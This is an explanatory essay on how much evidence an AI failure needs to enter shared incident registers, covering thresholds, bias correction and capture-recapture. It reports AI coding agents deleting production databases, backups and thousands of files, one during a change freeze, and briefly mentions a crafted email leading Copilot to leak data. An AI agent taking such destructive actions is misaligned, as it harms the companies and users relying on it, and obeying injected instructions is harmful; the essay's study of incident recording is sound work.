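# How much evidence an AI failure needs before it enters a shared safety record

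## What shared safety records are and how a report gets in

A shared safety record is a written entry about something that went wrong, held in a collection that people outside the affected organization can use. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) reviewed nine American industries that keep such collections, including aviation, dams and pesticides. Aviation's main voluntary system dates from 1975. Collections for artificial intelligence are newer. The AI Incident Database, which gathers mostly news articles about harm from AI, opened around the end of 2020, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) started an automated monitor of news stories in 2023. The European Union and California have also passed laws that require some AI companies to report certain failures to authorities. All of these depend on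 somebody submitting or publishing an account, and some accounts are wrong.

A user might post a screenshot with a caption saying that an AI agent has deleted a company's data. An agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task step by step, often without a person approving each step. The screenshot is weak evidence of an AI failure because it doesn't establish that the data is gone, that the agent rather than an employee deleted it, or that the company couldn't quickly restore it from a backup.

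Something very similar happened in April 2026. The Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* retells the account that Jer Crane, founder of the car-rental software company PocketOS, gave on social media. According to Crane, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds. Unlike a screenshot alone, this account had corroboration, meaning support from a second source that does not depend on the first. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes how the cloud provider, Railway, recovered the data and published a technical explanation of how the deletion had got past its safeguards. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

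### Reports, records and the events behind them

A *report* is one person's or organization's account of an event, such as Crane's post or Railway's blog post. A *record* is the entry that a collection's editors or software make for the event, and it may be based on several reports. The AI Incident Database has one record for PocketOS, number 1469, with three reports attached and the word "reportedly" in its headline. A *register* is any shared collection of records, public or confidential, that people use for counts.

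Counting reports instead of records would count one deletion three times. To avoid this, *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which pools records from three registers, treats one harmful event or one continuous episode as one incident and includes later lawsuits, fines and recalls in it. When it is unclear whether two records describe the same incident, the paper keeps them separate, on the reasoning that a duplicate does less damage than a merger that erases a real event.

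From here on, an *incident* is an event in which an AI system contributed to harm. A *near miss* is an event that could easily have caused harm but did not. A *hazard* is a weakness or danger not yet tied to a particular harmful event. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) call a hazard an "issue" in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*. One of their examples is research showing that small changes to a street sign can fool an image-recognition system, a weakness nobody had yet exploited at the time.

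Registers define "incident" differently, which matters when comparing their totals. The AI Incident Database counts near misses as incidents. The OECD uses "incident" only for harm that occurred and "hazard" for an event that could plausibly lead to such harm, so a near miss can count as a hazard.

### Three things that need proof

The sentence "an AI agent deleted the company's data" contains three claims: that the event happened, that an AI system contributed to it, and that harm followed or nearly did. Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the others.

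In a Swedish case from October 2026, unnamed sources told the newspaper *Aftonbladet* that a production company had given an AI agent access to a server, where it erased the finished season of a reality show, *The Challenge Sverige*. Örn (2026), in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*, reported this claim along with the first response from the broadcaster, TV4, which said that a technical breakdown had forced it to postpone the premiere and that it knew nothing about any AI. Five days later, Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reported that TV4's investigation had found that somebody deleted the show by mistake, a backup failed, and no AI was involved.

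An editor reading the first story had good evidence of the deletion and the harm, since TV4 had confirmed a breakdown and a delay. Only the unnamed sources said that AI was involved. Confidence in the whole claim can't exceed confidence in its least certain part, so an editor who is 99% sure of the event, 95% sure of the harm and 50% sure of the AI's involvement should be at most 50% sure that this was an AI incident. TV4's denial also came from an interested party, though TV4 was in a position to examine what had happened.

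Even when an AI system was clearly present, its role can be debatable. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) sorts 487 records by the AI's role. In 380 the agent acted, in 69 the AI was the target of an attack, in 36 a person acted on its output, and in 2 someone only elicited the behavior from it. The paper flags 113 of these classifications, nearly a quarter, as debatable, even though every record has a source and a supporting quotation.

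Whether a failure caused harm also needs a separate check. Kumar and colleagues compare two cases from the summer of 2025. In one, a coding agent on the platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a freeze on changes. In the other, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak data. They code the first as realized harm and the second as a demonstration, because nobody documented a customer who lost anything in the Copilot case.

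The harm from an incident can also shrink after it is first reported. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) includes the loss of reservations and customer records in its AI-generated reason for classing the event as an incident. Railway later restored the data, apparently in full. The facts of the deletion and the agent's part in it haven't changed, but the harm is now mainly an outage, which lasted 30 hours according to the OECD's record.

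### Two thresholds that look alike from outside

An *evidence threshold* sets how well supported a report must be before it becomes a record or counts in statistics. A *severity threshold* sets how bad an event must be before a register covers it, no matter how strong the evidence is.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares legal definitions of AI incidents, which mostly set how severe the harm must be. The OECD's definition covers "injury or harm" to health and any disruption of critical infrastructure. The EU's AI Act requires death or *serious* harm to health, or disruption that is *serious and irreversible*. California's SB 53 is narrower still, with categories built around death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk. The PocketOS incident would fall outside California's reporting duty even if every company involved fully admitted what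 happened. These severity thresholds don't specify how sure anyone must be that an event took place.

People confuse the evidence rule with the severity rule partly because a reader who finds no record of an event cannot tell whether the editors doubted it or thought it too minor. Investigators also gather evidence on a fatal crash but not on a minor failure, so a register that accepts only severe events will look well evidenced whatever its standard of proof. Kumar and colleagues keep the reasons for exclusion separate. They quarantine 52 leads that lack retrievable support and leave them out of all statistics. They exclude deepfakes, however well documented, because their registry covers only failures with a mechanism specific to agents.

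A badly drawn coverage rule can hide events that no one disputes. Wei and Heim cite research on American data-breach laws that exempted encrypted data, so companies did not report breaches even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. Asking for better evidence would not have helped, because the companies knew what had happened.

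### From event to record

Most events never reach an editor who could apply either threshold. *A simple classification of AI incident trajectories* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six successive filters between an event and a public database: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope.

Detection means that the harm occurs and someone can notice it. Their example of an event unlikely to be recorded is a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalizes people in certain postcodes. Each applicant sees only their own refusal, so noticing the pattern would require access to thousands of decisions. Automated monitors also miss some technical failures. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative-AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

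At the attribution stage, someone has to recognize the harm as an AI failure. Someone refused a loan may not know that a model made the decision. Mengesha and colleagues give lawsuits over algorithmic bias a moderate chance of inclusion, because the harm is detectable and documented but such cases run into difficulty at this stage or at disclosure. People made the opposite error in the Swedish story, when they saw an AI failure in something that, according to TV4, was not one.

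The next step is recording. Someone must create a trace of the failure, and the trace must survive. The credit-scoring case is lost at this step if the lender replaces the model before anyone has named the pattern. Online posts can also disappear. In September 2026 a developer wrote on Reddit that Anthropic's agent Claude Code had deleted 48,218 working files in under two minutes, after following folder links out of a test copy and into the real files. By the time InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) covered the story, the original post was gone. An editor checking the claim would have had to start from press accounts.

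An AI failure is disclosed only if the evidence it leaves reaches someone who will report it. Governments keep some terrorism-related incidents secret for national security reasons. In the credit case, no single borrower can afford to pursue the lender, and no journalist covers the story.

Capture is when the register picks up the report. Most contributors to the AI Incident Database send in articles they happen to have read, according to Mengesha and colleagues, so harm reported only in a small local outlet, in a language few of them read, tends to stay out. The last step, scope, removes events that do not fit the register's definition. A register that admits only realized harm would exclude the Copilot demonstration at this step.

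By contrast, Mengesha and colleagues describe two events that have a good chance of passing every filter. In one, an American chatbot produces a shocking output, which spreads on social media until the company issues a statement. In the other, a regulator investigates a fatal collision involving an autonomous vehicle. Both events are sudden, clearly about AI and easy to tell as a story.

The biases multiply from one filter to the next. Suppose, with invented figures, that one kind of event has a 90% chance of passing each of the six filters and another kind has a 60% chance. The first reaches the register 53% of the time (0.9⁶) and the second about 5% of the time (0.6⁶). A 1.5-fold advantage at each filter becomes an elevenfold difference in how often the events are recorded, even if everyone judges the evidence fairly. Editors apply the evidence threshold near the end of this chain, when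 they decide what to do with a report they have. Loosening it would not add the credit-scoring case to the register, because that case never produced a report.

### What a register is for

How much proof to ask for depends on how people will use the record. Registers serve at least four purposes, which call for different amounts of proof.

A warning becomes less useful the longer it is delayed, and a false alarm does little harm if it only prompts a check. Within days of the PocketOS deletion, Railway changed its programming interface so that customers can undo any deletion for 48 hours. Another cloud provider could have tested its own delete command on the afternoon of Crane's post, and would have learned something useful even if the post had been exaggerated. A single credible report, marked as unconfirmed, is therefore enough for a warning.

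To learn from a failure, engineers need to know its true cause. Whether anyone was hurt matters less, so the Copilot demonstration can teach them as much as a real theft would. But a studio that relied on the first version of the Swedish story would have banned AI agents from its servers and left its backups untested.

A consistent rule for admitting reports matters more than a strict one when measuring trends. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a constant reporting bias largely cancels out of a trend. If a register records a tenth of all events, and events double from 1,000 to 2,000, its count also doubles, from 100 to 200. If the editors relax their rule in between and start recording 15%, the count triples to 300. Measuring a trend in danger also requires a figure for exposure, which is the amount of use behind the count.

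Enforcement requires the most evidence, because a finding can cost a named company money and the company will contest it. Anonymous reports are poorly suited to enforcement because, as Wei and Heim note, investigators often cannot follow up with the person who wrote them. The first notice to a regulator can still contain little evidence. Wei and Heim suggest requiring companies to report severe AI incidents in phases, with a quick initial report that they complete later. The same authority would then apply a low threshold for the notice and a high one for the penalty.

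A single register can hardly serve all four. Wei and Heim found that few systems aim at both learning and accountability, because people who expect a fine do not voluntarily report their mistakes.

### Why near misses are hard to prove

In the PocketOS case, Railway's website held deletions for 48 hours, but commands sent through its programming interface took effect at once. If the delay had covered both, the agent could have issued the same command with the same access, someone at PocketOS would have undone it, and the car-rental firms would never have known. The agent's failure would have been identical, but there would have been no outage, no angry customers and probably no news story.

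Logs would still have existed, but outsiders do not hold them. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) that public databases contain only what someone has published or volunteered, while developers and deployers can collect full data on their own systems. To reconstruct an event, Sidhu and colleagues would want to know how users interacted with the system, what actions the agent took, and how its task or permissions had changed. They would also want the organization's records of approvals and design changes. Even the company that deploys the system may be unable to get some of this information, and keeping all of it raises privacy problems.

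A near-miss report also has to show that the event "could readily have caused harm", which is a claim about something that did not happen. Two engineers can agree on everything in the log and still disagree about whether the undo button was luck or a safeguard working as intended.

Leaving out near misses could mean losing much of what there is to learn. One hospital study that Wei and Heim cite found that about 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm, and another estimate puts near misses at up to 300 for each harmful event. Whether AI has similar ratios is unknown. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) describes how other fields collect such events. International aviation rules require investigation of near misses without assigning blame, and banking rules feed near-miss data into risk management. Sidhu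 and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI. A register that requires outside corroboration will contain very few near misses from inside AI companies. To include more, it would have to accept the word of the company, or of an employee who may be risking their job by reporting.

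## How the threshold changes the count

An editor who has only an employee's word for a near miss can make one of two mistakes. One is a *false admission*, which means publishing an event that did not happen or in which AI played no real part. The other is rejecting a real event, which then becomes a *missed case*, like any event that nobody reported. How much evidence the editor should ask for depends on how bad each mistake would be.

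### When to admit a report

Let p be the probability that a report is true, F the cost of a false admission and M the cost of a missed case. If the editor admits the report, the expected cost is (1 − p) × F, because there is a 1 − p chance that it is false. If the editor turns it away, the expected cost is p × M. Admitting it is cheaper when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

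p > F / (F + M)

On a list that warns cloud providers about AI agents deleting data, a false warning wastes an hour on a needless check, while a missed one could leave somebody without a database. If a missed case does four times as much harm as a false admission, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. In an enforcement file, a false entry could get a blameless company fined, so it might do four times as much harm as a missed case, and the threshold would then be 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. A report with a 50% chance of being true belongs on the warning list but not in the enforcement file, even if the editors of both agree about the evidence.

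The threshold depends only on the ratio between the harm of accepting a false report and the harm of rejecting a true one. Multiplying both harms by ten does not change the threshold, so a severe AI incident does not need stronger proof merely because it is severe. The same reasoning applies to criminal trials. Lawyers often cite the high stakes to justify strict proof, but Kaplow (2012) points out in *Burden of Proof* that high stakes also make it worse to free a guilty person.

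*Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding* (Günther, 2026) derives the same formula for criminal trials. If a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal, a judge should be at least 10/11 (about 91%) sure of guilt before convicting. Günther argues that this threshold can never be below one half, because a false conviction punishes someone who doesn't deserve it, while a false acquittal punishes nobody. That argument doesn't apply to a warning list that names no companies, so a threshold of 0.2 can be reasonable there.

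The formula assumes that the editor can only admit or reject a report, and that correct decisions do no harm. But an editor can also publish a report with the word "reportedly", as the AI Incident Database did for PocketOS. This label makes admitting a false report less harmful and so lowers the threshold, unless researchers ignore the label when they count entries.

The probability p also depends on what kind of reports usually come in. Kaplow (2013), in *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules*, separates this background rate from the strength of the evidence, which he measures by the *likelihood ratio*: how many times more often such evidence turns up when a claim is true than when it is false. In a register's terms, the editor should admit a report when

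likelihood ratio > (false reports / true reports) × (F / M)

If 700 of every 1,000 reports are false, a report needs a likelihood ratio above 9.3 (7/3 × 4) to enter the enforcement file, but only above 0.58 (7/3 × 1/4) to enter the warning list. If the number of false reports doubles, both thresholds double. A screenshot that was good enough for the warning list last year might then not be good enough this year, even if the harm from each kind of error stays the same.

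### Two checks on the same thousand reports

Editors are unlikely to calculate p for every report. A fixed check, such as requiring a second source, is easier to apply. A check's *sensitivity* is the share of true reports it accepts, and its *specificity* is the share of false reports it rejects. The table shows the results of applying two invented checks to the same 1,000 reports, of which 300 are true.

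| | Strict check | Loose check |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 50% | 95% |
| Specificity | 98% | 60% |
| True reports admitted | 150 | 285 |
| False reports admitted | 14 | 280 |
| Total admitted | 164 | 565 |
| Share of admitted reports that are true | 91% | 50% |
| True reports turned away | 150 | 15 |

The strict count is nearly 50% below the true total of 300, and the loose count is almost 90% above it.

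With the warning list's weights (F = 1, M = 4), the strict check's mistakes total 614 and the loose check's total 340. With the enforcement file's weights (F = 4, M = 1), the strict check's mistakes total 206 and the loose check's total 1,135. The loose check does better once a missed case has about twice the weight of a false admission.

The share of a register's entries that are true is a poor measure of its usefulness, and it favors the strict check. Kaplow shows the problem with an example about parking meters. The police ticket parked cars at random, and a coin toss decides which tickets stand. Since paying the meter makes no difference, nobody pays, so everyone who is fined is guilty, even though the fines deter no one. A register could likewise reach 100% by admitting only one thoroughly documented crash a year.

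### Correcting the count

If the editors know a check's sensitivity and specificity, they can work back from the number of admitted reports to the number of true ones. Epidemiologists do this for medical tests with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it from the fact that positive results are a mixture of true positives and false ones. Applied to a register, it is:

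true share = (admitted share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the strict check, this gives (0.164 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.50 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.144/0.48 = 0.3. For the loose check, it gives (0.565 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.165/0.55 = 0.3. The estimate is therefore 300 true reports out of 1,000 with either check.

The formula requires both the number of reports received and the number admitted. If a register keeps only the entries it publishes, the number received is lost and nobody can correct the count.

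If the assumed error rates are wrong, the calculated number of true reports will be wrong too, and sometimes impossible. An editor who believed that the loose check rejected only 40% of false reports would calculate that there were minus 100 true reports. Edwards and colleagues point out that such a result at least shows that the assumed rates can't be right. A smaller mistake can go unnoticed because the result is believable. If the editor thought the strict check had a specificity of 95% instead of 98%, the formula would give 253 true reports.

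To measure the error rates, somebody has to establish which reports in a sample are true. The sample has to be large and include rejected reports. In an HIV survey that Edwards and colleagues use as an example, 12 of 225 pregnant participants tested positive, or 5.3%. Correcting for the test's errors reduces this to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the true figure could be almost zero or well above 5.3%. Most of that uncertainty comes from the estimate of the test's specificity, which rests on a validation study with only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive.

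### When false reports multiply

Suppose that the next year there are again 300 true reports, but the false ones double from 700 to 1,400, perhaps because AI failures have become a popular subject or because the register has started collecting social media posts, where editors are finding more incidents. The strict check now admits 150 true reports and 28 false ones, for a total of 178, up 9% from the year before. The loose check admits 285 true reports and 560 false ones, for a total of 845, up 50%. Someone reading the loose register's annual totals could conclude that AI was becoming much more dangerous.

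The loose count would look almost the same if the danger had really doubled. With 600 true reports and the original 700 false ones, 850 reports pass the loose check, again an increase of 50%, and 314 pass the strict check, an increase of 91%. A reader can therefore tell a real doubling from a wave of false reports by the strict count but not by the loose one.

Mengesha and colleagues argue that a constant reporting bias cancels out of a trend. This holds for missed cases but not for false reports admitted to the record. The number admitted rises and falls with the number submitted, which can change for reasons unrelated to AI's safety.

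The correction formula still works here. The strict check admits 10.5% of the 1,700 reports and the loose check 49.7%, and the formula gives 300 real failures from either figure. But this requires the error rates to have stayed the same. Edwards and colleagues compare groups by applying the formula to each with its own sensitivity and specificity, and a register comparing years should do the same. If the new false reports come with convincing fabricated logs, last year's specificity will be too high for them, and the corrected count will show a rise that did not happen.

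A simple accuracy score can also mislead in the other direction, by making the editors seem to have improved when they have only received more reports that are easy to reject. The strict check gets 164 of its 1,000 decisions wrong in the first year (16%) and 178 of 1,700 in the second (10%).

### Estimating events that are on no list

The correction covers only events that somebody reported. *Capture-recapture* can use the overlap between two lists to estimate how many events went unreported. Biologists use it to count animals by tagging and releasing one batch, then later catching a second. If few animals in the second batch carry tags, the population is probably large, as *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) applies the idea to human deaths, using several reporting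 systems to estimate fatal incidents that none of them recorded.

Suppose register A has 120 AI incidents, register B has 90, and 30 are in both. Register A therefore contains a third of B's incidents. If it also contains a third of all incidents, there must have been 360 in total (120 × 90 / 30). The two registers together hold 180 different incidents, so neither recorded the other 180.

Now suppose that 20 of A's entries and 15 of B's are false. Two registers compiled separately are unlikely to contain the same invented event, so none of the false entries match and the overlap is still 30. Removing these 35 entries lowers the estimate by 110 events, to 100 × 75 / 30 = 250.

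The usual margin of error doesn't reveal the problem. Chapman's formula, a version for small samples that *Hepatitis A surveillance* uses, gives 354 for the original lists, with a 95% confidence interval of 268 to 440, which excludes the correct answer of 250. *Two-Source Capture-Recapture Method to Estimate the Incidence of Acute Flaccid Paralysis*, a study of paralysis cases in Italy, says the method requires every case on each list to be real.

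A strict check distorts the estimate less than a loose one does. If each register independently lost a random half of its incidents, they would have 60 and 45 with an average overlap of 7.5, and the capture-recapture formula would still give 360, though with a much wider margin of error. Cautious matching is a bigger problem. If editors kept doubtful pairs of records separate and so missed 10 of the 30 matches, the estimate would rise from 360 to 540.

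The method also assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that an incident in A is no more likely to be in B than any other incident is. If it is more likely, the estimate will be too low, and if it is less likely, too high. Estimates from AI registers are probably too low, because the registers rely on the same media coverage, which *Whose Risks Count?* describes as favoring large, English-speaking companies. For example, if there are 1,000 incidents, 100 famous and 900 obscure, and two registers each catch 80% of the famous ones and 10% of the obscure ones, each register has 170 incidents, and on average 73 are in both. The formula gives 396, about 40% of the true number.

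A third list lets statisticians model some of the dependence between lists, but not all of it. In *Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology*, Braeye, Verheagen and colleagues (2016) tested five methods on simulated populations of 5,000 patients, with three surveillance systems that each detected some of the patients. They ran eight scenarios with different kinds of dependence. No method was unbiased in all eight, and in the most complicated one the better methods were off by 20–30%.

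The estimate can also be badly wrong even when its 95% interval looks normal. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) used three incomplete logs to estimate how many actions AI agents had taken, then checked the results against a complete ledger. When records of actions that one log could not capture were a fifth more likely to go missing from the other two, the interval contained the true number in only 19% of trials, though it was hardly any wider than before. With two AI registers, false entries raise the estimate and shared news sources lower it, and the overlap between the registers isn't enough to tell which effect is larger.

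### How the rule changes who reports

So far the reports have been the same whichever check the editors used, but people take the rule into account when they decide what to do. Kaplow builds his analysis of trials around this. A low burden of proof deters more harmful acts because wrongdoers are more likely to be penalized. It also discourages harmless acts that a court might mistake for harmful ones, which Kaplow calls *chilling*. The best threshold then depends on how many people of each kind would change their behavior, which the formula F/(F + M) does not include.

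Kaplow regards a formula of that type as suitable for deciding what to do next, as when a doctor chooses a treatment. A warning list is much like this. An enforcement file is closer to a trial, where a stricter rule can produce more mistaken findings. Suppose 100 companies use AI agents in an unusual but safe way, and a regulator wrongly penalizes 10% of them, or 10 companies. If the regulator demands stronger evidence and the error rate falls to 5%, the lower risk might lead 300 companies to try it, and 15 would be wrongly penalized.

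By the same reasoning, a person will submit a report if the chance of admission, multiplied by what admission is worth to them, exceeds what they expect to lose by reporting. Suppose admission is worth 100 both to an honest employee and to a competitor who has made up a story. The employee expects to lose 30, mostly because they might be fired, and the competitor expects to lose 5. Under the loose check, the expected benefit is 95 for the employee and 40 for the competitor, so both report. Under the strict check, the benefits fall to 50 and 2, so the employee still reports but the competitor doesn't, as the editors wanted.

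But the strict check may also require the employee to obtain logs and consult a lawyer. If that raises the employee's cost from 30 to 60, the employee stays silent too. The register then has no false admissions from either of them, and no record of the near miss. Under-reporting, which researchers have measured in medicine, can get worse in this way while a register's entries look more and more reliable.

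False reports can also harm honest reporters by taking up checkers' time. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (2026), a mathematical model of whistleblowing in Britain's National Health Service, includes both genuine and vexatious reports. It assumes that investigating every report is a net loss for the checking body. If 30% of reports are genuine, investigating all of them is worthwhile only when the value of confirming a genuine one is at least 3.3 times the cost of an investigation. If the number of false reports doubles, the genuine share falls to 18% and the required value rises to 5.7 times the cost. Enough false reports could therefore lead a register to stop investigating, even if the honest reports are as good as before.

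In the model, the body always upholds reports of the most severe violations, because outsiders can verify them, and always dismisses reports of the most trivial ones. For violations in between, its decision can depend on how much support a report attracts. Many AI near misses would fall in this middle range, since they could have been serious but left nothing for outsiders to see. An employee who reports one may need the backing of colleagues, who would also be risking their jobs.

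A register could discourage false reports without silencing honest ones by changing who has to produce the evidence. Hay and Spier (1997) argue that courts can use the burden of proof to keep down the total spent on gathering evidence. For an AI near miss, the company can usually search its own logs far more cheaply than an employee can copy them. The register could ask the employee only for the date, the system and a description of what happened, then require the company to produce the logs. Enforcing this would take a regulator with legal powers, since a volunteer-run database could only request the logs.

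## Two databases built from news reports

The editors of the AI Incident Database cannot compel a company to hand over its logs. They work from news articles, court filings and other public documents, and they treat the result as a collection of allegations, which they do not try to judge. Daniel Atherton, the database's lead editor, and Sean McGregor, its executive director, explain the rules in the second version of their *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (2026), dated October 1.

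The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor also relies on news reports, but language models make most of the decisions that Atherton and McGregor leave to an editor. The monitor records about eleven times as many incidents. Much of that difference comes from each database's rules for counting incidents and the labor that goes into counting them.

### Five questions and one source

Before creating a record, an editor of the AI Incident Database has to answer five questions:

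1. Is there a specific event, as opposed to a trend or a general risk?
2. Can the editor identify an AI system, even if nobody has named the exact model?
3. Did the system help cause the harm?
4. Was there harm, or a credible near miss, beyond ordinary inconvenience?
5. Does at least one source support the essential facts, and can the editor express the remaining doubt without speculating?

The fourth question sets a low severity threshold. An unjustified account suspension can qualify, but a chatbot outage does not, even if thousands of people complain, unless it causes further damage, such as interrupting emergency care. The fifth question sets the evidence threshold.

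For the third question, editors use a *but-for test*, which asks whether the harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without the AI system. If so, it is not an AI incident. In one of the guide's examples, a company collects employee data for an AI program and then exposes it through misconfigured access controls. This is not an AI incident because the same controls would have exposed data collected for any other purpose. A harm can pass the test even if the AI system was not its only or main cause. For example, a fraud that uses a cloned voice can pass even though the software did what its maker intended and a criminal chose the victim.

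Applying the test to fraud can also take a lot of guesswork. In Incident 1505, scammers reportedly told a mother in California that they had kidnapped her daughter, and used a clone of the daughter's voice to convince her. Kidnapping scams are older than voice cloning, and nobody can know whether this mother would have paid without hearing the cloned voice. The editor has to judge what probably would have happened, usually from a single news story.

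One adequate source is enough for a record, but some sources are better than others. Atherton and McGregor rank the documents on which an editor might base a new record:

1. a primary public document, such as a court filing, a regulator's notice or a company's disclosure
2. an independent report with clear sourcing
3. a specialized or local source with facts that nobody else has
4. a firsthand social media post, if it is the only direct evidence and the editor can preserve or corroborate it

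A company knows what it did but may be guarded about blame, partly because it fears liability, while a journalist is independent but may have seen only part of the evidence. Atherton and McGregor consider a record strongest when it combines both kinds of source. They also discourage editors from using articles that repeat earlier coverage without adding reporting, since ten articles based on one post are still one source.

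The ranking is a guide to where editors should start, and even a source at the bottom can support a record. Because the fourth item reads "preserved *or* corroborated", a single post saved by an editor could be enough. PocketOS would have qualified on Jer Crane's post alone, before Railway confirmed anything. The AI Incident Database's *About* page includes a request that people submit an event even if they are unsure whether it qualifies.

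### "Allegedly" in place of exclusion

Editors deal with doubt mainly through wording. If the only evidence is a lawsuit or somebody's claim, the title should contain a word such as "allegedly" or "reportedly". If a company admits the event, the title can state it as fact but should still hedge any harm or cause that the company disputes. A finding by a court or regulator can be stated without hedging. If the defendant settled without admitting anything, the wrongdoing is still "alleged".

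Hedged wording can justify a lower evidence threshold, but at present it hardly helps readers tell weak records from strong ones. In the August *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) lists the 148 records that the database added from May to July. Of the first 122 titles, 116 contain "reportedly", "allegedly", "purportedly" or a related word, which leaves six unhedged.

The hedges also don't consistently match the evidence. One title uses "reportedly sanctioned" for four lawyers whose citations an AI system had apparently invented, while a title about a different case uses only "sanctioned". A sanction is a court's own act, so under the guide's rules both titles could state it as fact.

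### Who prevented the harm

The database counts a near miss, which the guide calls *near harm*, only if something outside the AI system prevented the harm. It excludes cases where a safeguard built into the system worked as designed.

In one of the guide's examples, a robot behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power. This counts as near harm because someone could have been hurt if the worker, who is outside the system, had not intervened. In another example, a robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down. This event usually stays out of the database, even though the original malfunction could be identical, because the robot's own safeguard contained it.

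In real cases, it can be hard to say where the AI system ends. An earlier roundup by Atherton includes Incident 1374, in which an AI-generated sepsis alert reportedly prompted staff to start giving a dialysis patient fluids that might have been inappropriate, and a clinician intervened. Counting this as near harm treats the clinician as outside the system. But the guide's definition of an AI system can include human operators and the workflow around them, and a hospital could argue that clinicians routinely check such alerts.

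The guide leans toward the hospital's view in a similar case. A lawyer who finds an invented citation in a private draft has normally found a product error, not an incident, even though the lawyer, like the clinician, is not part of the software. The draft may have been further from causing harm than the fluids were, but then the decision depends on how close the harm was, and the rule about outside factors sets no threshold for that.

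The rule also affects trends. If a factory fits all its robots with automatic shut-offs, the number of near-harm records from that factory should fall, even if the robots malfunction as often as before. The drop would reflect the reduced danger to workers, but it would be a poor measure of how reliable the robots' AI is.

### When later reporting reverses a story

Some records will turn out to be wrong when the evidence threshold is low. When new reporting undermines the core of a story, Atherton and McGregor tell editors to stop processing it or revise the record. If nothing still supports the AI's involvement, editors may have to reclassify or remove the record.

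The first Swedish newspaper story about *The Challenge Sverige* could have passed all five questions, and an editor could have created a record with "reportedly" in its title. After TV4's investigation, the editor would have had to reconsider the record.

The wording of a record can also become more certain. According to the August roundup, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell "reportedly" filed a bankruptcy motion containing AI-generated errors (Incident 1558). The October guide's example title is about the same motion, but it omits "reportedly" and states that the motion "contained" the errors.

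The guide's passage on reversed stories includes no examples or count of records that editors have withdrawn. A count would give a minimum for the number of records admitted in error. Researchers could look for withdrawals by comparing two of the database's dated copies, which anyone can download. They would need to check each record number missing from the later copy, because some would be duplicates that editors had merged.

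### What nobody can find out

Even careful editors cannot resolve every doubt. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) reviewed the database, which then had more than 750 incidents, for cases that were hard to handle with its methods. They describe the kinds of problem they found but do not estimate how common each one is.

Some problems concern what to count as one incident. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm entered the process, or when the harm ended, since many children went into foster care. The database has one record for the whole affair, but an editor could justify making one for each family, which could add thousands of incidents to the total without any new evidence.

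Other problems come from missing information. Paeth and colleagues distinguish information that is *unavailable* to the editor from information that is *unattainable* by anyone. The configuration of a company's model may be unavailable to an editor, but the company can look it up. If the company never logged what the system did, or somebody destroyed the logs, that information is unattainable. A law that forced companies to report would help only with the first kind of gap. Paeth and colleagues put causation partly in the second category, because the but-for test depends on what would have happened without the AI system, which nobody can observe.

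They recommend that editors record the uncertainty rather than demand more proof, because aviation and cybersecurity have similar gaps and still keep useful records. The Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy, one of the classification schemes attached to the database, does this for technical causes. An annotator marks each cause as "known" or "potential" and records the supporting text and the reasoning. In a robotaxi crash, for example, a sensor failure would be known if the report contained a finding that the sensor had failed, and potential if the annotator inferred it from the way the car moved. Editors can later upgrade or downgrade the label.

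With these labels, a researcher can select only the known causes and check whether a pattern still holds, which the word "reportedly" does not allow. At the time of the review, however, the labels covered 188 incidents, about a quarter of the database. They also apply only to why a system failed, so the harm can remain in doubt even when a record's technical explanation is well supported.

A second scheme, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, classifies the harm and had been applied to 214 incidents. Its designers revised their definitions and examples several times to make annotators agree more often. Annotators still disagreed, though less often. Intangible harm, such as damage to someone's rights, was especially difficult because annotators often couldn't tell whether it had happened or only could have.

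### The OECD's automated monitor

OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a process that runs every day without an editor approving each entry. It begins with Event Registry, a news-monitoring platform that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event". The monitor takes the events that involve AI, about 1,000 a day, and puts them through several steps:

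1. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, reads a summary of each event and discards those that seem irrelevant. A larger one, GPT-4o, classifies the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated events.
2. The same models classify the individual articles, and the event takes the most common label. If two of three articles describe a hazard, the event becomes a hazard.
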